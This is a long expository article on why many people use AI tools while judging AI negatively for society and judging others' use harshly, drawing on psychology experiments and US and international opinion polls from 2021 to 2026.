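# Public hostility to AI and personal enthusiasm for it

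## The apparent contradiction, and what was known before ChatGPT

Many people who use artificial intelligence are hostile to it in general, or think less of other people who use it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, use of generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) has risen each year while opinion of it has worsened. Psychologists, communication researchers and pollsters have studied this mostly since 2023, using much older ideas.

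A hypothetical office worker drafts most of her emails with a chatbot. She types a few notes, lets it turn them into paragraphs, changes a sentence and sends the result. When her father dies, a colleague writes her a kind note. Some weeks later she learns that he drafted it with the same chatbot, and she is annoyed because she would rather have had two clumsy lines. If a pollster asked her that evening whether AI does society more harm than good, she might well say it does, but she would still use the chatbot the next morning.

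### Three objects of attitude

Her reactions concern different things: AI's effect on society, her own use of it, and other people's use of it. There may be some hypocrisy in this, but she judges each on its own grounds. When she thinks about society, she thinks about jobs, schools, elections and the power of a few companies, and her own emails make no noticeable difference to any of those. She judges her own use by whether it saves time and gets things right, and she knows what she put in and what she checked. She sees only the result of her colleague's use, so she has to guess how much of the note was his, and the guess affects what she thinks of him.

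A poll on AI and society is therefore weak evidence of what people think of their own use of AI, or of other people's. A commuter can drive to work every day and vote for fewer cars in the city centre without contradicting herself. Conversely, an engineer who expects AI to cure diseases may still resent a machine-written condolence. A pollster who wants to measure attitudes to personal use, or to other people's use, has to ask about them directly and specify the task.

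The task matters because the office worker used the chatbot for routine emails, while her colleague used it for a condolence note. If she would never use it for a condolence note herself, she is applying one rule to everybody. A self-other gap is a difference between how people judge or predict their own AI use and how they judge or predict other people's. She shows one only if she would excuse in herself what she resents in him. To find such a gap, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only the person.

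Social psychology distinguishes attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable evaluations of something, from behaviour, which is what a person does. People often use AI more than their attitudes towards it would suggest. *Social Media Clones* (2025), a design study of AI systems that write on a person's behalf, describes earlier work on a "trust paradox", in which people are far more willing to use AI-enabled technology than their trust in its capabilities would suggest.

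A group's descriptive norm is what its members commonly do, and its injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. The office worker may believe that half the people on her floor draft with a chatbot and that none of them would want to admit it in a meeting. A survey that counts users measures how common AI use is, not whether people approve of it. People can be wrong about either norm, since they see little of what their colleagues do alone at a keyboard.

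### Effort and blame

Part of what annoyed her was how little effort the note had taken to send. People tend to judge a work better when they believe it took more effort, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt introduced the idea in 2004 with three experiments, on a poem, on paintings and on medieval arms and armour. In the poem experiment, as Big Think describes it, the researchers told half the participants that a poem had taken four hours to write and the other half that the same poem had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. The experiment on paintings had the same result, and the stated hours influenced self-described art experts as much as novices. Effort affects people's judgments most when quality is hard to assess directly.

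The evidence for the effort heuristic is weaker than its fame suggests. Ziano and colleagues repeated the first two experiments in 2023, and *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. With participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, they reproduced the result for paintings but not for the poem. A revised attempt at the poem on another platform also had mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008) had already found a limit to the effect in *Of great art and untalented artists*. Whether people inferred high quality from effort depended on whether they had in mind that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. The experimenters prompted participants with one idea or the other, and in a subtler version changed only whether the question about quality or the one about talent came first.

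So readers don't necessarily mark down everything a machine helped to write. Someone who thinks a good budget summary requires a good tool has little reason to mind that it took four minutes. But the time spent on a condolence note is a large part of what the sender gives. Also, Kruger and colleagues compared faster human makers with slower ones, and no machine did any of the work.

The effort heuristic is about works, and textbooks offered the actor-observer difference to explain judgments of the people behind them. Jones and Nisbett proposed in 1972 that people attribute their own actions to the situation and the same actions in others to stable traits. By this account, an office worker who used a chatbot would say he had too many emails to answer, but would think a colleague who did the same was lazy.

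The claim has not held up as a general law. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports a meta-analysis of 173 studies in which the average difference was close to zero, and zero after a correction for unpublished null results. But the predicted difference did appear for negative events, and it reversed for positive ones. The classic version could therefore still apply to AI use, provided the observer already regards that use as bad, which is part of what needs explaining.

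Malle and colleagues proposed a replacement for the classic hypothesis. People explain a deliberate act either by the agent's reasons (what she believed and wanted when she decided) or by the background to those reasons, such as character, upbringing or culture. Suppose Kim did not vote. "She thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives a reason, which requires the speaker to take Kim's point of view. "She is lazy" gives background, which does not. Actors tend to give more reasons and less background than observers do. Six studies found systematic support for the asymmetries the theory predicts and none for the classic hypothesis. Malle and colleagues attributed the differences partly to what actors and observers know and partly to the wish to make a good impression. Both explanations apply easily to a person who uses a chatbot in private and is later asked why.

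### Advice from algorithms

Other psychologists had been studying whether people will rely on a machine at all. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Over 15 trial cases, some participants saw how a statistical model performed, some saw how they performed themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's later forecasts or their own. Those who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform them. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

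*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the reverse with a different design. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the true weight), and could then revise their guesses. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. These results are consistent with the 2015 studies, because the participants in the later experiments had not seen the algorithm err, and the people in the 2015 studies who had seen no results did not avoid the model either. People start out fairly willing to rely on a machine but forgive its mistakes less readily than a person's.

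Both teams also found that people were more willing to choose an algorithm over someone else's judgment than over their own. When Logg and colleagues let participants stake a bonus on an algorithm or on another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm; when the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction between two of their studies, and suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. Participants in these studies were choosing between a machine and a person, not judging someone for using a machine, so the results don't show a self-other gap in AI use. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues had studied such judgments in 2013 and found, as Dietvorst and colleagues note, that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than for seeking it from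 a human.

Another result in the 2019 paper bears on descriptive norms. Logg and her colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment and decision-making, to predict how participants in the romantic-attraction experiment had responded. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given algorithmic advice about 11 points more weight.

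### The host-profile experiments of 2019

In all this work the machine gave advice or made a forecast, whereas in the office worker's case it wrote to one person on behalf of another. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiments to show that such help can reduce trust in the sender. The experiments used profiles from Airbnb, the home-rental website, because guests choosing a host often have little more than a short self-description to judge by. Human hosts had written every profile, and the researchers changed only what readers believed about who or what had written it.

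In the first study, participants rated ten host profiles of 37 to 58 words, five that readers in earlier research had found very trustworthy and five very untrustworthy. They rated from 0 to 100 whether the host would keep a clean and safe home, care about the guest's needs, and refrain from cheating or harming the guest. One group believed that the hosts had written the profiles. The other watched a ten-second video of an invented system and read that the site's AI wrote the profiles from information the hosts supplied. Among the 389 people whose answers passed the quality checks, average trust was 66.64 in both groups. The ratings did distinguish between the two sets of profiles, which were almost 18 points apart.

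In the second study, the researchers showed new participants the same ten profiles and told them that AI had written some and the hosts had written the rest, without saying which. Participants scored each profile from 1 ("definitely human-written") to 6 ("definitely AI-generated") and rated the host. The more strongly they suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. For the trustworthy set, trust was about 2.5 points lower for each step up the scale. For the untrustworthy set, the difference was under one point, perhaps because those hosts had less trust to lose.

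But suspicion and distrust could also go together because a reader who dislikes a host for some unrelated reason may find his profile machine-like as well. To address this, the researchers chose the profiles for the third study in advance. Eighty people scored 100 profiles for how machine-written they seemed, and the researchers kept the 15 that seemed most like AI and the 15 that seemed most human, all of roughly average trustworthiness. They then randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The averages below are derived from the regression estimates that Jakesch and colleagues report.

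| Condition | What readers believed or did | Trust, human-like profiles | Trust, AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Hosts wrote everything | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Unlabelled | A mix, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Labelled | A mix, with AI-like profiles marked as generated | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Primed | A mix; readers scored each profile for AI before rating trust | 69.4 | 66.2 |

When readers thought that hosts had written all the profiles, they trusted the AI-like ones slightly more than the others. When they thought that hosts had written some and AI had written the rest, they trusted the AI-like ones less. Readers in the labelled condition had no doubt about who or what had written each text, so uncertainty cannot be the whole cause of the lower trust. Jakesch and his co-authors named the pattern the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

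The randomised effect is modest, a shift of roughly three to five points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group. In the unlabelled condition, it is statistically significant only in the model that allows for some people being more trusting than others. The difference is much larger within the primed group, where hosts whose profiles readers judged "definitely human-written" scored 16.6 points above those whose profiles they judged "definitely AI-generated". But this comparison, like the one in the second study, is based on readers' own suspicions, so it is ambiguous in the same way.

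Jakesch and his co-authors suggest that a mixture matters because people who know each other only through text read a great deal into small cues. On this account, readers ignore authorship when every profile has the same kind of author, but treat it as a cue when some profiles are written by AI and others by people. They did not test this directly, and another explanation fits equally well. On a site where AI writes every profile, a host has made no choice that sets him apart, so using AI tells a guest nothing about him. Participants' written comments point towards this second explanation. They rarely complained that generated profiles were inaccurate, but they missed emotion and authenticity, and some blamed the host. One explained the use of AI by the host's character, as observers tend to do, calling such profiles handy but a bit lazy and adding: "Which makes me question what else they'll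 be lazy about."

It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond Airbnb. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists chats, online dating and email among the settings where later researchers have seen it, and adds that most people cannot reliably tell AI text from human text, so some of the distrust must fall on people who wrote every word themselves. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no such effect for text messages, and notes that readers may react to AI differently on Airbnb, a place of business, than on social media. The 2019 participants were American online workers who imagined a trip and did not have to book a room.

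The researchers also did not ask whether readers had ever let software write for them, or whether they would have used the system in the video for their own profiles. They did measure general attitude to AI, which in the first study only weakly predicted trust in hosts (a coefficient of 0.08, against 0.30 for trust in people generally). We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether readers who marked down hosts they suspected of using AI would have used such a tool themselves. Researchers began to compare people's own use with other people's only in 2023.

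## Public opinion and AI use, 2021 to 2026

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. About twice as many said they were more concerned than excited as said the reverse. When Pew asked in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. By then about half of American adults were using AI chatbots.

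The apparent contradiction comes largely from polls like these. But the people who use AI may not be the same people who worry about it, so the totals don't show anything about individuals without further analysis.

### Concern and excitement since 2021

Pew's question changed slightly over those years, as Roser notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). In 2021 Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn to do human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2026 it asked simply about AI. The possible answers stayed the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend. But a question about programs that recognise speech may make people think of dictation software, while "AI" in 2026 probably makes them think of chatbots or news of layoffs. Some of the rise in concern may come from this change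 in wording.

Most of the rise in concern about AI came before mid-2025. Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*, which summarises Pew's results, reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when 10% were more excited than concerned. The share was two points higher a year later, but that difference could be sampling error.

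Gallup, an American polling company, and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion is clearly worse than in 2023 only among adults under 30. In that group, the share fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 47% in 2026.

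Both series show that Americans' opinion of AI has not improved while use has grown enormously, though it is too strong to say that they like AI less every year. The lack of improvement is odd, since people usually warm to a technology they find useful.

Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs than about AI in general. In the same Gallup survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more. Among AI experts, 39% expected fewer and 19% expected more.

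### What a middle answer does to the figures

Roser compared Pew's June survey with four others from 2026, all based on probability samples. These pick people at random from the whole population, for instance by calling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Opt-in panels let anyone sign up, and their results can be badly wrong. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and the figure was 3%.

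All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the answers offered. Gallup and Bentley offered "equal amounts of harm and good", which 52% chose, while 39% chose more harm and 9% more good. Quinnipiac University also asked about harm and good in a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, and 89% chose one or the other, with 55% expecting more harm and 34% more good. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's survey but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

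If the two samples held roughly the same opinions, the middle answer drew 25 points from the optimists and 16 from the pessimists, so people who lean towards a good opinion of AI seem to hold it weakly and say "both" when they can. The comparison is rough, because the surveys also differed in wording, method and date. Still, it suggests that Pew's ratio of more than five to one, which comes from a question with a middle answer, reflects how few Americans are simply excited about AI, and that many more than 9% think it will do some good.

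Strong opinions about AI are mostly negative. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post in October 2026, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good". The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, also found more negative views than positive. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give about any catastrophe an interviewer mentions.

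Pollsters have also asked about the speed of AI development, and the results agree closely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026 in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In October, 64% said it was developing "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). These results are weaker evidence of hostility than they seem, because someone can like a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly.

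### How many people use AI

Pew's headline figure for chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but Pew changed this question too. In 2024 it asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, but only of people who had heard of chatbots, and it counted the 28% who had heard nothing about them as non-users. In 2026 it asked everybody "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would have answered yes to the old question but should answer no to the new one, so the real growth is probably larger than 16 points.

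The figures for ChatGPT alone go back further. The share of adults who had used it was 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, after the same change in wording, 44% said they used it. The share using ChatGPT rose by about ten points in the year when Pew's measure of concern barely moved.

AI use at work has also grown quickly, from 21% of U.S. employees in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, according to Gallup figures reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13% of employees used it daily.

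The number of "AI users" depends on how often someone must use AI to be counted. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot every day and half never use one, according to Pew's February figures. In the same month, YouGov (2026), which polls an opt-in panel, found that 63% of Americans had used AI at some point and 23% used it regularly. When an article says that most Americans use AI and most are worried about it, the first majority may depend on people who have tried a chatbot only once or twice.

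Most adults who don't use chatbots choose not to. Among all non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54% gave concern about their personal information. Only 3% said fear of being judged was a major reason, and 11% said it was a minor one. Fear of judgment therefore keeps few people from using AI, although it might lead some people to keep quiet about using it.

### Expectations for society and for oneself

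The February survey is especially useful because Pew asked the same people about AI's effect on society and its effect on them personally, with the same answer choices.

| Expected effect of AI over the next 20 years | On society | On oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 4% | 6% |
| Somewhat positive | 12% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 19% |
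| Very negative | 20% | 12% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

More people expect AI to harm society (40%) than to benefit it (16%). They are less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, but more still expect harm (31%) than benefit (23%). The individual answer that differs most is "very negative", which 20% expect for society and 12% for themselves.

Since 23% of adults expect AI to benefit them personally and only 16% expect it to benefit society, at least 7% must expect a benefit for themselves but not for society. By the same reasoning, at least 9% expect harm to society but not to themselves. The true shares could be much larger.

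The difference between personal and social expectations is clearer when adults are grouped by income. Among upper-income adults, 34% expect AI to benefit them personally and 24% expect it to harm them, but 23% expect it to benefit society and 33% expect it to harm society. Lower-income adults are pessimistic about both. The better-off may be right, since a lawyer with savings can gain from software that eliminates a clerk's job.

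Most people can be right that they are doing better than their society as a whole, because a society is more than the sum of its members' private fortunes. Elections or schools can get worse while most people's own lives go on much as before.

Opinions also differ across the areas that "society" covers. In a 2024 Pew survey, 44% of the public expected AI to have positive effects on medical care, but only 24% on education and 23% on jobs, according to The Next Web (2026). In the same survey, 17% of the public expected a positive effect on the United States as a whole, compared with 56% of AI experts. Optimists about AI were therefore already almost as rare in 2024 as in 2026, when 16% expected a positive effect on society.

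People who judge "AI" may be thinking of something other than the chatbot they use. When Pew asked in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% mentioned robots and science fiction, and the rest gave many other answers or none.

Neither of Pew's questions about effects measures a self-other gap, since someone who has never used a chatbot can answer both. The survey's questions about what chatbots do for their users relate more closely to personal use.

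Among chatbot users, 61% said that chatbots help their productivity and 9% said that they hurt it. The figures for how informed they are were 58% and 10%. Users were more divided on creativity, with 43% saying that chatbots help it and 22% that they hurt it. Most saw no effect on their happiness (74%) or their relationships (72%). Pew's headline percentages are about half as high because they count all adults, including the half who don't use chatbots. Among all adults, three in ten said that chatbots help their productivity and about one in five said that they help their creativity. Adults under 30 were almost evenly divided on creativity, with 25% reporting help and 20% harm.

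Pew also asked users how much they enjoy using chatbots, and 36% said a great deal or a fair amount, 38% said "some", and 25% said not too much or not at all. Many people apparently use chatbots because they are useful rather than because they enjoy them. This makes the contrast between their use of chatbots and their views on AI's effect on society less strange.

### Whether the same people hold both views

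Half of adults use chatbots and 40 per cent expect AI to harm society, but these could in principle be entirely different people. If *a* per cent of a population have one characteristic and *b* per cent have another, then at least *a* + *b* − 100 per cent have both, because two groups that total more than 100 per cent of the population must overlap. If the sum is below 100, the minimum is zero. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group.

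Among adults, 49% use chatbots and 16% expect AI to have a positive effect on society. The other 84% comprise the 40% who expect harm, the 31% who expect good and bad equally and the 13% who are unsure. Even if all the optimists used chatbots, they would make up only a third of users. At least 33% of adults, or two thirds of users, therefore use chatbots without expecting AI to have a positive effect on society.

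This proves that most users are not optimistic about AI's effect on society, but people who are unsure or expect as much good as bad are hardly hostile. If we count only those who expect harm, the two shares add up to 89% (49% + 40%), so the groups need not overlap at all. The two figures are often cited together, but they show only that anywhere from none to 40% of adults could both use chatbots and expect AI to harm society.

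Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, 48% expect AI to harm society and 14% expect it to benefit society. The first two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults, or about a fifth of young users, must both use chatbots and expect harm. The margin of error for this age group is 4.3 points, and if both shares were too high by that much, the minimum would still be about 5%. Since 86% of young adults don't expect a benefit, at least 52% of them, or nearly four fifths of young users, use chatbots without expecting AI to benefit society. In the survey's other age groups, the shares who use chatbots and who expect harm don't add up to more than 100%, so they don't prove that the two groups overlap.

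To get more than a minimum estimate, we need a survey that breaks opinion down by use. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC surveyed a probability-based panel of 1,090 adults in November 2025. It asked how often they used AI in their personal lives and whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. The last column of the table below multiplies each group's size by its share of pessimists.

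| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Society will be better | Society will be worse | Pessimists in this group, as share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 66% | 31% | 6.5% |
| Weekly | 16% | 50% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Occasional | 26% | 30% | 63% | 16.4% |
| Never | 38% | 19% | 65% | 24.7% |

The first three rows of the last column add up to about 30%, so roughly three in ten American adults use AI in their personal lives and expect it to make society worse. Among people who use AI personally, 48% expect it to make society worse and 47% expect it to make society better. Users make up more than half of the people who expect AI to make society worse.

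The overlap between AI users and pessimists is large, but slightly smaller than it would be if use and opinion were unrelated. In that case, 63% of the pessimists would be users, and the overlap would be about 34% of adults. People who use AI tend to have a better opinion of it, but the link is weak enough that tens of millions of Americans both use AI and are pessimistic about it.

More than half of these pessimistic users use AI only occasionally. Only about one adult in 15 both uses AI daily and expects it to make society worse. Occasional users are almost as likely as people who never use AI to expect a worse society (63% against 65%). But they resemble frequent users in their trust of AI, since 56% have at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of people who never use it. People can evidently come to trust a chatbot's answers without changing their minds about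 AI's effect on society.

The figure of three in ten depends on NORC's wording. Respondents could say that AI would make "not much difference", which 9% did, but they could not say that it would do equal good and harm. With Pew's wording, which allows that answer, 40% of all adults expected harm, against NORC's 54%. If AI users were as likely as other adults to choose that answer, the share of adults who both use AI and expect harm would fall to around 22%, or a little over a third of users. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that some users would still expect harm if the question offered a middle answer. NORC's groups are also small (about 230 daily users), so any percentage in the table could be off by several points.

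Ipsos (2026) reports in its AI Monitor, an international survey, that about as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and that these are often the same people. Adults under 35 were the most likely to report each feeling, with 56% excited and 52% nervous, so at least 8% of them felt both.

Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025, when Gallup was preparing questions for a worldwide survey. When asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose. An Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's 15th employee, but worried about jobs in his country and feared that AI would kill people. Some participants wanted to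 separate the effects on themselves from the effects on others. One in the United Kingdom was not very worried for themselves but worried about jobs, particularly for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the either-or question with separate yes-or-no questions about each emotion.

### The worried West

Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, and Gallup plans to extend the survey to 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across the 37 countries, but that people in Western countries express high levels of worry.

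*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, the exceptions being the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Like Pew's research, the poll also found a difference between people's expectations for themselves and for society. In 25 countries, a majority of the adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but in only 18 did a majority expect it to be good for their country.

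Within countries, people who use AI more generally trust it more, feel better about it and expect more good from it. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports exceptions, including people who felt positive about AI but said they did not trust its results. Countries where more people use AI also tend to feel more positive about it, but the United States is an exception, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also rank near the top for worry, though he had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

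Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026), a French news report on the study, reports that 74% of Americans are worried about AI, as are 68% of those who use it daily. Only 36% of Americans think AI will mostly help the country. In Singapore, 77% expect AI to help their country, and 46% use it daily, the highest share in the study. Canada is closer to the United States. There, 29% use AI daily, more than half of those users have fears about it, and 64% of Canadians who have heard of AI say it worries them.

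The 68% is compatible with the NORC survey, in which only 31% of daily users expected AI to make society worse. Gallup asked about each emotion separately, so a person could report worry along with several pleasanter feelings. A daily user could therefore worry about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Worry is common even among people who are, on balance, in favour of AI.

It is uncertain whether worry about AI is mainly Western. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds distrust almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world, which would leave out the Netherlands, and high trust in Africa, South America and Asia. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that about half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States and Australia, but also in Italy, Greece and Brazil. Across the 25 countries surveyed, a median of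 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), which draws on a later Pew survey of 37 countries (separate from Gallup's), reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Wealth may therefore describe the pattern better than language or "the West", though Brazil and Singapore, which is rich, don't fit.

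Diego-Rosell suggests that the three exceptions in his study may have arisen because people already lived with a lot of worry and stress, which affected their answers about AI. This is plausible for Palestine. He adds that his data can't be used to separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

It is also unclear whether using AI improves people's opinion of it. Diego-Rosell calls this the biggest unanswered question. Experience may make people more comfortable with AI, people who are already comfortable may use it more, or something else may encourage both. In NORC's survey, for example, Americans with degrees were more likely than those without to use AI and to trust its answers, perhaps because their jobs give them more practice with it and more to gain from it.

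Millions of Americans started using AI between 2023 and 2026, but national opinion of it did not improve, which is evidence against the idea that use alone makes people much fonder of it. Men and women also use chatbots at nearly the same rate (50% and 47% in Pew's survey), yet only 11% of women expect AI to have a positive effect on society, half the share of men. Neither comparison is decisive, because bad news about jobs may have offset a real effect of experience, and men are somewhat more likely to use chatbots daily. A survey that followed the same people from before they first used a chatbot to a year or two afterwards would be better evidence.

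## The first comparisons of own use with other people's use, 2023 and 2024

Two research teams, one in psychology and one in marketing, published studies in 2023 and 2024 that asked people about their own and other people's use of AI. Participants in both projects thought other people relied on AI more than they themselves did. But the teams got opposite results on acceptability, which is how permissible people think a use of AI is, rather than how likely.

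### Expected use of messaging tools

In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied tools that alter a message between sender and receiver, for instance by making a text more persuasive, a voice happier or a face on a video call more attractive. The paper appeared first as a preprint and later in the *British Journal of Psychology*. In *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, Setionago (2026) notes that the researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, when ChatGPT either did not exist or was a few weeks old.

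In the first study, 477 British adults looked at six examples, which were weak and strong versions of three tools, for text, voice and video. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how acceptable it would be for someone to use each one openly, how acceptable it would be to use it secretly, how likely others were to use it, and how likely they were to use it themselves. The average likelihood rating was 3.73 for others and 2.80 for themselves. Open use scored 3.41 for acceptability and secret use 2.72.

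Participants saw these questions together, which may have encouraged them to give contrasting answers. In the second study, the researchers therefore divided 765 American adults at random into four groups. Participants judged either their own use or other people's use, and the tools either disclosed the AI to the receiver or did not. Everyone saw three examples, all of the strong kind, and answered on scales from 0 to 100.

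| Second study, United States | Own use | Others' use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected use (0 to 100) | 40.4 | 71.4 |
| Acceptability (0 to 100) | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Rise in expected use per extra point of acceptability | 0.78 | 0.34 |

The gap in expected use persisted in the second study, where each participant answered either for themselves or for others, not both. It was about 23% of the scale in the first study and 31% in the second. The difference between open and secret use shrank to about three points (56.9 against 53.6) and was no longer statistically significant. People apparently object to secrecy mainly when a question draws their attention to it.

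The preprint says that people overestimate others' use, but the researchers did not measure anybody's actual use. They reason that if the participants resemble the population, their predictions for themselves should match, on average, their predictions for everyone else, but the figures were 40 and 71. This assumes that participants used the scale in the same way for both questions. Someone asked "how likely are others to use this?" may instead rate the chance that at least some people will use it, which is close to certain for almost any product. Some participants may also have understated their own likely use. The title of the published version is more careful and claims only that people have different expectations for their own use and for others'.

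The paper's most pessimistic conclusion comes from the last row of the table. Among participants judging their own use, those who found a tool ten points more acceptable were, on average, about eight points more likely to expect to use it. Among those judging other people's use, the same difference in acceptability went with a rise of only about three and a half points. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people expect their own use to be responsible, meaning it follows what they find acceptable, but don't expect this of others.

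The weaker link can be explained without assuming that people expect others to be irresponsible. A man who thinks face-altering software is vain knows that many people disagree, so his opinion predicts his own behavior better than theirs, even if he believes they all act on principle. To show that he expects irresponsibility, a researcher would have to ask what he thinks others find acceptable and whether he expects them to stick to it.

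The averages fit the pessimistic conclusion somewhat better. Participants rated the likelihood of using the tools about 12 points lower than the acceptability when they judged themselves, and about 14 points higher when they judged others. But likelihood and acceptability are different quantities, so a 50 on one scale is not equivalent to a 50 on the other.

The most surprising result is that participants rated other people's use as slightly more acceptable than their own. The difference is under five points but statistically significant, and it goes against the idea that people excuse in themselves what they condemn in others.

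Purcell and colleagues offer several explanations. People may hold others to a lower standard, come to accept whatever they believe to be common, or think that others need the tools more. A further result suggests that some people may avoid a tool because of what using it would reveal about them. Participants who believed that using such tools reveals something about a person's character expected to use them less, by roughly four points for every ten-point increase in that belief (a figure derived from the regression estimates). The same belief made almost no difference to how much they expected others to use them.

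### Who did the work, the user or ChatGPT

Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk (2024), in *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder*, studied ChatGPT rather than tools that alter messages, and looked at how much of the work it did rather than how often people would use it. They ran nine studies with 4,498 people in total, and preregistered seven of them, recording their predictions and methods beforehand. The tasks included job applications, student assignments, brainstorming and creative work, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2024), where all three researchers worked.

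Half the participants made something with ChatGPT or imagined doing so. ResponseSource's *New Research Reveals How Blind We Are to the Influence of AI*, a press release about the research, adds that some recalled a task they had already done. The other half thought about someone else making the same thing, possibly with ChatGPT's help. Everyone then divided the credit for the result between the person and ChatGPT, in shares adding up to 100%.

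People who judged their own work gave themselves about 54% of the credit and ChatGPT 46%. People who judged someone else's work gave that person about 38% and ChatGPT 62%. Although the first group gave ChatGPT nearly half the credit, it gave the human about 16 points more than the second group did.

Celiktutan and her co-authors traced this difference to beliefs about how people use the tool. Participants thought that they used ChatGPT mostly for inspiration, getting ideas from it but doing the work themselves, and that others used it for outsourcing, having it do the work for them. Participants also considered their own use more acceptable than other people's.

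Science Says' *It's ok if I use AI, but not if you do*, a marketing newsletter's summary of the paper, reports that participants rated their own use of ChatGPT as 12.6% more acceptable than someone else's for a cover letter and 11.2% more acceptable for an assignment. They also thought they were 38.7% more likely than others to use it for inspiration and help rather than for outsourcing. The newsletter gives the difference in estimated contribution as 22.4%, but 54 is about 42% more than 38, so the size of the gap probably varies between tasks or with the method of calculation. On any of these figures, the gap between self and others is larger for beliefs about how people use ChatGPT than for judgments of whether that use is acceptable.

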